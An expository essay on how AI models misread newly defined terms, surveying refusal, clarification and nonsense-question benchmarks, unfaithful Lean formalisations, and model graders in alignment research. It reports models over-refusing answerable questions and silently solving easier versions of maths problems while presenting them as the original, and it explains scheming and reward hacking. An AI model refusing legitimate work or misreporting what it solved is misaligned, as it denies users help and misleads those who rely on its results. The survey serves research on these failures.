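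A contract assistant usually has to judge whether it can answer a question from the passages it has received. In *RefusalBench*, Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) took 200 questions that leading models could answer from an accompanying text. They then had models follow 176 recipes to introduce flaws such as ambiguity, contradictions, missing information and false premises. One question originally asked when the East India Company took control of India. The altered version asked only about "the company", and its text also mentioned the Dutch East India Company. Some flaws were mild enough that a careful reader could still answer. For the rest, the model being tested had to refuse and name the flaw.

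Claude Sonnet 4 did best when there was one document, refusing for the right reason on 73.0% of the flawed questions. With several documents, its rate fell to 36.1%, and DeepSeek-R1 did best at 47.4%. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates are probably out of date, but the averages across models differed greatly by kind of flaw.

| Flaw | One document: answered anyway | One document: named the flaw | Several documents: answered anyway | Several documents: named the flaw |
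|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | 50% | 31% | 32% | 38% |
| Missing information | 12% | 88% | 57% | 29% |

Models nearly always noticed missing information when given one document, but when given several, they answered anyway more than half of the time. A system that searches long contracts typically supplies several passages. A missing definition may be even harder to notice. The missing item in RefusalBench is often what the question asks for, such as the name of a chief executive, whereas a clause without its definition appears to contain everything needed for an answer.

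Refusing more often does not solve the problem, because models that missed fewer refusals generally also refused more questions they could have answered. GPT-4o failed to refuse only 4.3% of the questions it should have refused, but it refused more than 60% of those it could have answered. When Muhamed and colleagues asked models to rate their confidence, more than 73% of responses had the maximum rating, but only 40% to 69% were right. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for longer improved its refusals by less than one percentage point.

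### Knowing when to ask

A model can ask for missing information instead of refusing. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, studied this in agents, models that carry out a task over many steps. The agents shopped in a simulated web store or did chores in a text-based household. In half of the tasks, Matsnev removed details from the request, such as a product's colour or where to put a mug. If an agent asked for clarification in one of these tasks, it received the full request and carried on.

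All the agents were allowed to ask. In the simplest version, an agent reported one number, its confidence in its next action. In Matsnev's version it first rated how incomplete the request was, from 0 to 1, and had to ask if the rating was 0.5 or more. Precision is the share of the tasks on which the agent asked that really were incomplete, and recall is the share of incomplete tasks on which it asked. The F1 score combines the two:

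F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The table averages Matsnev's results for five models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek V3.2.

| Task and method | Precision | Recall | F1 | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping, confidence only | 26% | 14% | 0.18 | 10% |
| Shopping, separate rating of the request | 45% | 48% | 0.46 | 10% |
| Household, confidence only | 72% | 34% | 0.39 | 41% |
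| Household, separate rating of the request | 71% | 70% | 0.68 | 37% |

The separate rating made agents ask far more often when they needed to, which supports the idea that doubt about a request differs from doubt about an action. But an agent that always asked would have a precision of about 50%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 0.67. That F1 is higher than the new method's on shopping tasks and roughly equal to it on household tasks, because F1 does not account for how burdensome a needless question is. The method decided correctly whether to ask 68% of the time on household tasks, compared with 50% for always asking, but only 49% of the time on shopping tasks.

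Asking more questions did not lead to more completed tasks on average. DeepSeek's success rate in the household fell from 54.0% to 22.9%, while the other four models together improved from 38% to 41%. Matsnev found that, in tasks failed only with the new method, agents often debated at length whether the request was clear, then gave little thought to what to do. None of the tasks involved a newly defined term. The agents had to guess whether a user had an unstated preference, and the request usually contained some hint that a detail was missing.

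### Made-up jargon

Tests with meaningless terms are closer to the case of an undefined term. In *PhantomBench*, Jung and Gonen (2026) built 62,411 names and terms by recombining parts of real ones, such as "entermolecule chemistry", and kept only those that never appeared in a collection of 2.6 trillion tokens. Six small open models treated a term as real in 33.4% of cases when asked what it meant, but in only 16.2% when asked whether it existed. The rate ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. Models that abstained more often on invented terms also tended to abstain more often on real ones, so part of the difference between models is general caution.

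The effect of the wording suggests an easy precaution of asking a model whether the supplied text defines a term before asking what the term means. Asking whether the term exists would not help with "Trademarks", because that term exists whether or not the text defines it.

A model that abstained on every unfamiliar word would also miss meanings it could work out from context. *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?* (2026) reports that two models could not define the queer slang word "lesbotorium" on its own but correctly worked out its meaning from a sentence. With a familiar word such as "bear", models tended to give the general meaning unless the context suggested another.

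BullshitBench, by Peter Gostev, contains 100 nonsensical questions that use real terminology from software, finance, law, medicine and physics. Three models grade each reply on whether it clearly rejects the question. Arena, a company that compares AI models, published results in early 2026 for 88 combinations of model and reasoning setting. Claude Sonnet 4.6 clearly rejected 91% of the questions, Qwen 3.5 78%, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro 48% each, and DeepSeek V3.2 13%. Newer models have since replaced most of these. Extended reasoning did not reliably help and made several model families worse, perhaps because training rewards them for solving whatever problem they are given.

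These scores measure whether a model objects to nonsense, which is different from whether it notices it. In the critique *BullshitBench v2*, Ashita Orbis cites a question about the "Fiduciary Intensity" of a board resolution. Gemini 2.0 Flash replied that this was not a standard legal term, proposed a definition and went on to answer. All three judges gave the reply zero. A keyword search found similar explicit warnings in about 6% of the replies that the benchmark counts as accepting nonsense. Orbis also offers another explanation for the effect of reasoning, which is that reasoning made many models' replies longer, and the grading rules penalise a reply in which the answer outweighs the objection.

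Whether the Gemini reply was a failure depends on what the user needs. A reader might overlook the warning and take the invented measure seriously. But if a term in a contract is undefined, it is sensible to say that the term is non-standard and then state an assumed meaning. *AbstentionBench* (2025), another test of when models should hold back, tells its judge to count a reply as abstaining if it points out a problem with the question.

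BullshitBench also contains only nonsense, so a model that objected to everything would score 100%. In Wagner's results, Llama challenged 57% of sound questions when told to look for false assumptions, so excessive objection is a real danger. A real agreement could define a phrase like "Fiduciary Intensity", and a model that has learned to reject odd terminology might reject that legitimate definition too. The benchmark would not detect this.

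### Checks that do not depend on confidence

If a model's uncertainty is not a reliable sign of misunderstanding, a system can check the model's interpretation every time. The simplest check is to have a program match the capitalised terms in a contract passage to their definitions and supply those definitions, along with any others they refer to. Ordinary search is not enough, since it found the needed definition in under half of Wu and Xiao's contract tests. They recommend storing each definition with its source, its scope and links to the clauses or exhibits it refers to.

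Looking the definition up is the check with the best evidence on newly defined terms. Supplying the source definition corrected most errors in Wu and Xiao's controlled questions. They supplied the text directly, though, so getting the same benefit in practice depends on the program finding the right definition. Extra text can also make right answers wrong, as it sometimes did in their larger contract set.

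Common benchmarks would miss most of the benefit of adding definitions. Adding them changed scores by at most 0.3 points on a task where models extract clauses from contracts, and by at most 1.1 points on one where they judge whether a contract supports a given statement. Extraction depends on a clause's content, while a definition matters mainly for deciding whether a particular case falls under it.

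Another check is to have the model decide a few borderline cases after it reads the definition but before it sees the user's question. Someone who knows the document then compares its decisions with the correct ones. This exposes a misreading even when the model is confident, and because the model hasn't seen the question, it cannot adjust its interpretation to fit an answer it has already reached. A person should choose the cases, because a model that has missed a second meaning is unlikely to write a case where the two meanings give different answers. Researchers have used borderline cases to score models, but apparently not yet as a safeguard before real work with newly defined terms.

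A system can also compare the model's restatement of a definition with the source, although a match may only mean that the model copied the wording. A different model or a person should make the comparison, since the same model may repeat its misreading. Ejaz and colleagues found added qualifiers for established software terms, but nobody seems to have measured how many misreadings of new definitions this comparison would catch.

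### An illustration

Suppose a lease says, "The Tenant shall repair any damage to the Premises within 30 days," and a user asks whether the tenant must repair a cracked window in the flat. Given only that clause, a model would probably say yes with high confidence.

A program detects the capital letter and finds the definition: "Premises means the interior of Flat 4, excluding windows and outer doors, together with the Storage Area." It then looks up "Storage Area", which is defined as a locked room in the basement. Before the model sees the user's question, it has to decide two test cases. The first is whether the tenant must repair a dented outer door. The answer is no because the definition excludes outer doors, but a model that keeps the ordinary meaning would answer yes. The second is whether the tenant must repair the plaster in the basement room. The answer is yes, but a model that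 ignores the linked definition would probably answer no. If the model gets both right, it goes on to the user's question and should answer that the tenant need not repair the window.

Now suppose the cracked window is in the basement storage room. The lease is unclear about whether the exclusion covers that room as well as the flat, and another search would not settle it. The model should explain both readings and ask whether the parties agreed on anything else. If the user doesn't know, the model should decline to choose between the two readings.

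A check is worthwhile if it saves more time than it takes. If a wrong answer wastes an hour, a one-minute search is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of error by more than 1.7 percentage points. A question that delays the user by ten minutes has to lower it by more than 16.7 points. In Wu and Xiao's larger, deliberately difficult contract set, the definitions reduced the error rate by 5.3 points. With the same reduction, a one-minute search would prevent an average of 3.2 minutes of wasted time, while a ten-minute question would take more time than it saved. If a wrong answer wasted an eight-hour working day, however, a reduction of 2.1 points would be enough to justify asking.

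## Confident misreading in mathematics and alignment research

In the lease example, a misread word produces one wrong answer about one window. A misreading can do more harm in technical work because people build on each other's results. If a model misreads a term at the start of a proof or an experiment, every later step can be valid and the result will still answer a different question from the one asked. Checking whether each step is valid won't reveal the error.

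If misreading a term always leads to a wrong answer, the earlier formula for the chance of a correct answer reduces to r × a, where r is the chance of having the right sense and a is the chance of reasoning correctly from it. With ten steps that are each 99% reliable, a is about 90%, so if r is 80%, the chance of a correct answer is about 72%. Checking the steps perfectly would raise it only to 80%.

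### Failures on research mathematics

In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions from their own unpublished research. They tested GPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think on these in February 2026, and the best answers were right or essentially right for only two questions. The mathematician who posed each question then described what went wrong.

*Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) sorts these accounts into four kinds of failure. Two of the four can involve definitions, though none is specifically about them.

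| Failure | What the model does | Can a misread definition cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Citation fabrication | Cites a paper or lemma that does not exist | Rarely |
| Premise smuggling | Asserts an important claim as well known, without proof | Sometimes |
| Silent reformulation | Solves an easier problem and presents it as the original | Often |
| Local-to-global gap | Gets each local step right but never checks that they fit together | Rarely |

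The clearest cases of models changing a problem without saying so came from a question about "interpolation" polynomials, a variant of some better-known ones. The question asked for a random process whose long-run behaviour matched a formula built from these polynomials. In some attempts, the models dropped the word "interpolation" and solved the problem for the better-known polynomials, a version other mathematicians had already solved.

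The same question asked for a "nontrivial" process and redefined that common word to mean one whose transition probabilities are not described using the polynomials themselves. The models' best answers used a standard method that builds a process directly from the target formula, which the definition rules out. Sometimes they replaced the polynomials with an equivalent formula, which satisfied the wording of the definition but not its purpose. Such a reformulation isn't necessarily a misreading, because the model may have understood the definition and looked for a way around it.

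Another question was whether a single function works for every object in a large class. In some attempts, the model chose a different function for each object, which is much easier. In some of these attempts, it said that it had solved a weaker problem. Only the attempts where it didn't say so could be confident misreadings, and even then the model may have understood the question but not admitted that it hadn't answered it.

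Abouzaid and colleagues had kept only questions that models could restate in their own words before answering, but the restatements did not prevent these failures. Similarly, a model with potemkin understanding can define a concept correctly and still fail to apply it.

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee also audited eight proofs that Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weaker model, wrote for three of the questions. None was correct. Each relied on at least one unjustified premise, but none contained a confirmed fabricated citation. In two proofs, the model applied results from the classical version of a theory unchanged to the modified version that the question specified. This resembles falling back on a term's ordinary meaning. But the audit had only one auditor, its automated tools could not detect silent reformulation, and its questions were chosen to study the first two failures. It therefore does not estimate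 how often models misread definitions, and nobody recorded the models' confidence.

Models improved quickly after that. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports that by June 2026, at least one of four systems had solved seven of the ten problems in a second set. One rejected submission still proved a different, weaker theorem than the one posed. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that in the third set, whose results appeared in October, GPT-6 Astra solved seven problems and a system called ProofCouncil solved nine. A third system, based on Claude Opus 5.5, solved three and declined to submit answers to five.

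In November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since 1859. Misreadings do not stop AI from solving very hard problems. But the terms in famous conjectures are easy to interpret because they have had settled meanings for decades and appear throughout the training data. A lemma from unpublished work, by contrast, may depend on a term that its author defined last month.

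### What a proof checker guarantees

Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language for writing theorems and proofs. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) explains that software checks every step of a formal proof down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does this. If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms and the definitions it uses, but the kernel cannot check that the statement means what its author intended.

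Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematics blog, illustrates the problem with Fermat's Last Theorem. The post writes the theorem in Lean as

∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n.

This looks right, but Lean's natural numbers (ℕ) include 0. Since 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false. Lean still accepts it as well-formed, although nobody could prove it.

Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, also gives unusual meanings to some other familiar terms. For convenience, it defines the inverse of a matrix that has no inverse as the zero matrix. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model used this definition to formalise the claim that a nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. Under Mathlib's definition, the set containing only the zero matrix meets these conditions but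 does not contain the identity, so the formal statement is false. Anyone who reads "inverse" in the ordinary sense will miss the error. A GPT-5.2 judge gave the translation 6 out of 10 for faithfulness, and a Gemini 2.5 Pro judge gave it 10. Three human reviewers gave it 10, 5 and 2.

These two mistakes would be discovered as soon as someone tried to prove the statements, but other mistakes make a statement easy to prove and so can go unnoticed. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives several Lean versions of the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. One of them reverses the order of "there is" and "for every", so it requires only that for each point there is some point at which the function is at least as large, which is always true because each point can be compared with itself.

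| Formal statement | Compared with the intended theorem | Result of trying to prove it |
|---|---|---|
| Fermat's Last Theorem with 0 allowed | Too strong | Impossible, because it is false |
| Matrix theorem with Mathlib's inverse | Too strong | Impossible, because it is false |
| Maximum theorem for sets that may be empty | Too strong | Impossible, because it is false |
| Maximum theorem with the order reversed | Too weak | Easy, and Lean accepts the proof |

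The last row is the dangerous one, because the user receives a valid proof of something trivial under the name of a real theorem.

Other people had already settled the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis. It was part of Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the statement and the proof separately. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly Mathlib's statement, and several proof checkers accepted the proof. In *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean*, Fukui (2026) argues that once a kernel can check proofs, the most important thing for humans to review is the formal statement.

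Reviewing the definitions behind a formal proof can be a large job. The AI company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and the Xena post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most intricate ones carefully. The post argues that the best evidence for the definitions is that Axiom's system proved the theorem. The proof is good evidence against a definition that leaves out a group, since the list would then be incomplete and the theorem false, but it is weaker evidence against a definition that accidentally includes too much.

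Sometimes the confusion comes only from how people describe a result. Of 290 OpenAI results released with Lean code in October 2026, around 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never claimed that it did, but a reader who heard that the paper "was checked in Lean" could easily assume that the main theorem had been checked.

### How often formal statements are unfaithful

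Zhang and colleagues measured how often models change the meaning of a theorem when they translate it into Lean. They took 227 statements from university textbooks and counted a translation as faithful if Lean accepted it as well formed and two model judges each gave it at least 9 out of 10. Lean accepted 87.2% of the translations by an agent based on GPT-5.2, which could search Mathlib and read Lean's error messages, but only 57.7% counted as faithful. Human reviewers confirmed that 54 of the 67 translations that Lean accepted and the judges rejected were wrong, or 23.8% of all 227.

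On average, access to the error messages raised the agent's share of well-formed statements by 49 percentage points, but 22 of those points came from statements that failed the test of meaning. A model can remove errors by changing what the theorem states.

Newer models did much better. Without tools, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 produced well-formed statements 94.3% and 96.0% of the time, and the GPT-5.2 judge accepted 83.3% of each model's statements. Two stronger models reviewed the 54 rejections and attributed only 4 to errors in the translations. Most of the others came from the judge's mistakes or from flaws in the textbook statements. Nobody reviewed the translations that the judge accepted, so the true error rate could be higher. These public textbooks may also have been in both models' training data, and their terms are mostly standard.

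Improvement in the translators changes what a rejection means. Let e be the share of translations that are wrong, m the share of wrong ones that the judge misses, and f the share of right ones that it rejects. The share of rejections that are justified is

e(1 − m) / (e(1 − m) + (1 − e)f).

If a judge accepts 10% of wrong translations and rejects 10% of correct ones, 79% of its rejections are justified when 30% of the translations are wrong, but only 8% when 1% are wrong. So if the judge's error rates stay fixed, its rejections are less likely to be justified as the models it judges get better.

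These results concern whether models understand definitions. In *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization*, Feng, Mao and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether models notice that they lack one. They gave models pairs of informal and formal statements, along with the definitions and conventions from the source. In one pair, a linear algebra textbook uses F for either the real or the complex numbers, but the formal version covers only the complex numbers. Experts had accepted that version as correct in an earlier collection, so people miss such differences too.

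Given the surrounding text, GPT-6 Astra judged whether a whole statement was faithful with an average accuracy of 93.1% across faithful and unfaithful statements. It was much worse at finding every defect, which it did in only 34.3% of defective statements and 4.5% of those with two or more defects. The overall verdict is enough for a user who only wants to reject bad statements, but someone trying to repair them could fix one defect and leave another.

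The researchers then withheld the informal context and allowed the models to label a judgement "undecidable". Without that context, 85 of the pairs had reasonable readings that led to opposite verdicts. Astra recognised only 28.2% of these as undecidable. When the researchers supplied context that fixed one reading, Astra judged both versions correctly in 96.9% of cases. For 52 of the 85 pairs, it got both versions right with the context and gave a definite verdict in all three attempts without it. So it could apply either reading, but usually did not notice that it had chosen one. The test recorded only verdicts, not confidence ratings, so Astra may have been less sure on these pairs.

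Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) warn in *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* that a rushed attempt to formalise everything would probably do lasting damage. For example, a faulty definition could enter a library and thousands of later theorems come to depend on it. They and others argue that errors could spread this way, whereas formal statements that don't match the intended mathematics are well documented.

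### Models that grade behaviour

Alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems act as people intend, also gives ordinary words special senses. "Scheming" usually means that a model pretends to share its developers' aims while secretly pursuing others, so a model that only makes a plan is not scheming. "Reward hacking" means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend, which need not involve breaking into anything. A "corrigible" system lets people correct it or shut it down, whereas in ordinary use the word describes something that can be put right, such as a mistake. Researchers disagree about the details, so it matters which definition a paper uses.

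Researchers often have one model grade another's behaviour against such a definition, because they don't have time to read thousands of transcripts. But the grader may not follow the definition closely. In *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues gave models definitions that were written by experts, written by a model, altered, or swapped between labels. Good definitions could improve accuracy, but the models often relied on their existing understanding of a label instead, particularly in general tasks. Explicit definitions helped more in specialised tasks. "Deception" and "harm" are general words, so graders may be more inclined to use their ordinary meanings.

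Researchers often look for grading problems by comparing several graders. In the Lean translation study, a third model, Claude Sonnet 5, agreed with the two original judges' combined verdict on 89.2% of the agent's statements. Three human experts agreed with one another on 76% to 91% of the statements in one sample, but on only 70% to 75% in a second sample of mostly rejected statements. The models were thus no less consistent than the experts.

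Graders can disagree without either having misread anything. In one case, both model judges gave full marks to a translation that left a property implicit in the type of an object. Two human reviewers rejected it and one accepted it, because the criteria did not specify whether an implicit property counts as stated, and both readings were defensible. In another case, GPT-5.2 gave grades of 10 and 2 to two models' essentially identical translations of the same theorem, so ambiguity in the theorem cannot explain the difference. Agreement is no more reliable as evidence of whether graders have misread, because different models can consistently make the same errors.

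### A grader that misreads "deception"

Suppose a research team wants to know how many of a model's 1,000 replies are deceptive. The team's rubric counts a reply as deceptive only if it contains a false statement and the model's written reasoning shows an intention to mislead the user. In ordinary use, people also call a chart or a food label deceptive when nobody meant to mislead. A grader that uses this looser sense will flag every false statement that could mislead someone.

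Of the 1,000 replies, 40 meet the rubric for deception and another 110 contain honest mistakes. The grader flags all 150, so it reports a deception rate of 15% when the true rate is 4%. Its verdicts are still right on 890 replies, so a random check would put its accuracy at 89%, which may look acceptable. If it reports 95% confidence in every verdict, its confidence doesn't separate the 40 correct flags from the 110 wrong ones.

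The team then trains the model further. It becomes more accurate, so honest mistakes fall to 40, but deliberate deception rises to 60.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Replies that meet the rubric | 40 | 60 |
| Replies with honest mistakes | 110 | 40 |
| True rate of deception | 4% | 6% |
| Rate that the grader reports | 15% | 10% |
| Share of the grader's verdicts that are right | 89% | 96% |

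The team would report that training had cut deception by a third, although deception had risen by half. Every calculation after the grading would be correct, and the grader's accuracy would have improved.

Correcting for the error rate measured before training would not fix the result after training. Before training, 15% of replies are flagged and only 27% of those meet the rubric, so the true rate is 4%. Applying the same correction after training gives 2.7%, less than half the true rate, because the mix of mistakes and deliberate deception among the flagged replies has changed.

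A person could easily find the error by applying the rubric to a random sample of 20 flagged replies from before training, and would expect about 15 to show no intent to mislead. The team could also have the grader judge separately whether the statement is false and whether the reasoning shows intent to mislead, and include some honest mistakes with known labels among the test cases.

### Written specifications

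Developers also write specifications that describe how their models should behave, and use them to train the models or judge their answers. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) tested such specifications by giving twelve leading models over 300,000 scenarios that forced a choice between values. In scenarios where the models disagreed strongly, violations of the specification were 5 to 13 times as common as in the others.

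The study attributes much of this to the documents, which contain ambiguous wording and principles that contradict each other. If two principles conflict, even a model that understands both perfectly must break one. The disagreement therefore helps identify passages that need rewriting, but it does not show how many violations come from misreading a clear definition or how confident the models were.

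Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, redefines a common word. The models are meant to prioritize safety, which here mainly means not undermining appropriate human oversight of AI. Many people would take "safe" to mean unlikely to cause harm of any kind. In a hypothetical case, a grader using that broader sense might mark down a frank answer about medicine as unsafe, although the answer has nothing to do with oversight. The constitution explains the reasons for its priorities at length, which should help a careful reader choose the intended sense. There seems to be no published count of such mistakes.

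### Models that do alignment research

A model that carries out a whole study has more opportunities to change the question. To test whether a training method reduces scheming, it has to choose what to measure, write the test scenarios, grade the results and summarise them. If it treats scheming as any plan the user did not request, it may run a sound experiment on unrequested planning and report that scheming fell by half. People who read only the summary would take "scheming" to mean whatever they normally mean by it.

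This is an argument by analogy with mathematics, where models have demonstrably replaced a problem with an easier one. There does not seem to be a documented case in which a model's misreading of an alignment term changed a published safety result. The analogy is also imperfect because the people who posed the mathematical questions already knew the answers and could recognise a substitution, while nobody knows the result of a new alignment experiment in advance.

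Ordinary precautions will probably catch most such errors. Referees spotted the submission that proved a weaker theorem, and the Lean community checked the statement of the Riemann hypothesis separately from its proof. Making an argument explicit can also help its author find gaps. When Fukui, a psychiatrist, formalised his long paper on magic squares in Lean, he found that it rested on a claim he had never proved. The newest models rarely mistranslate textbook theorems, and they follow short redefinitions almost perfectly. An alignment team can add a few borderline cases to its tests with little effort.

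But these precautions work best when the checker has the definition. GPT-6 Astra could judge either reading of a theorem once the researchers supplied the relevant context, but it seldom noticed when that context was missing. A reviewer, human or model, who reads in a summary that scheming fell by half needs the study's definition of scheming and a sample of the graded transcripts. Even a much stronger model could not tell from the summary alone which behaviour had become rarer.
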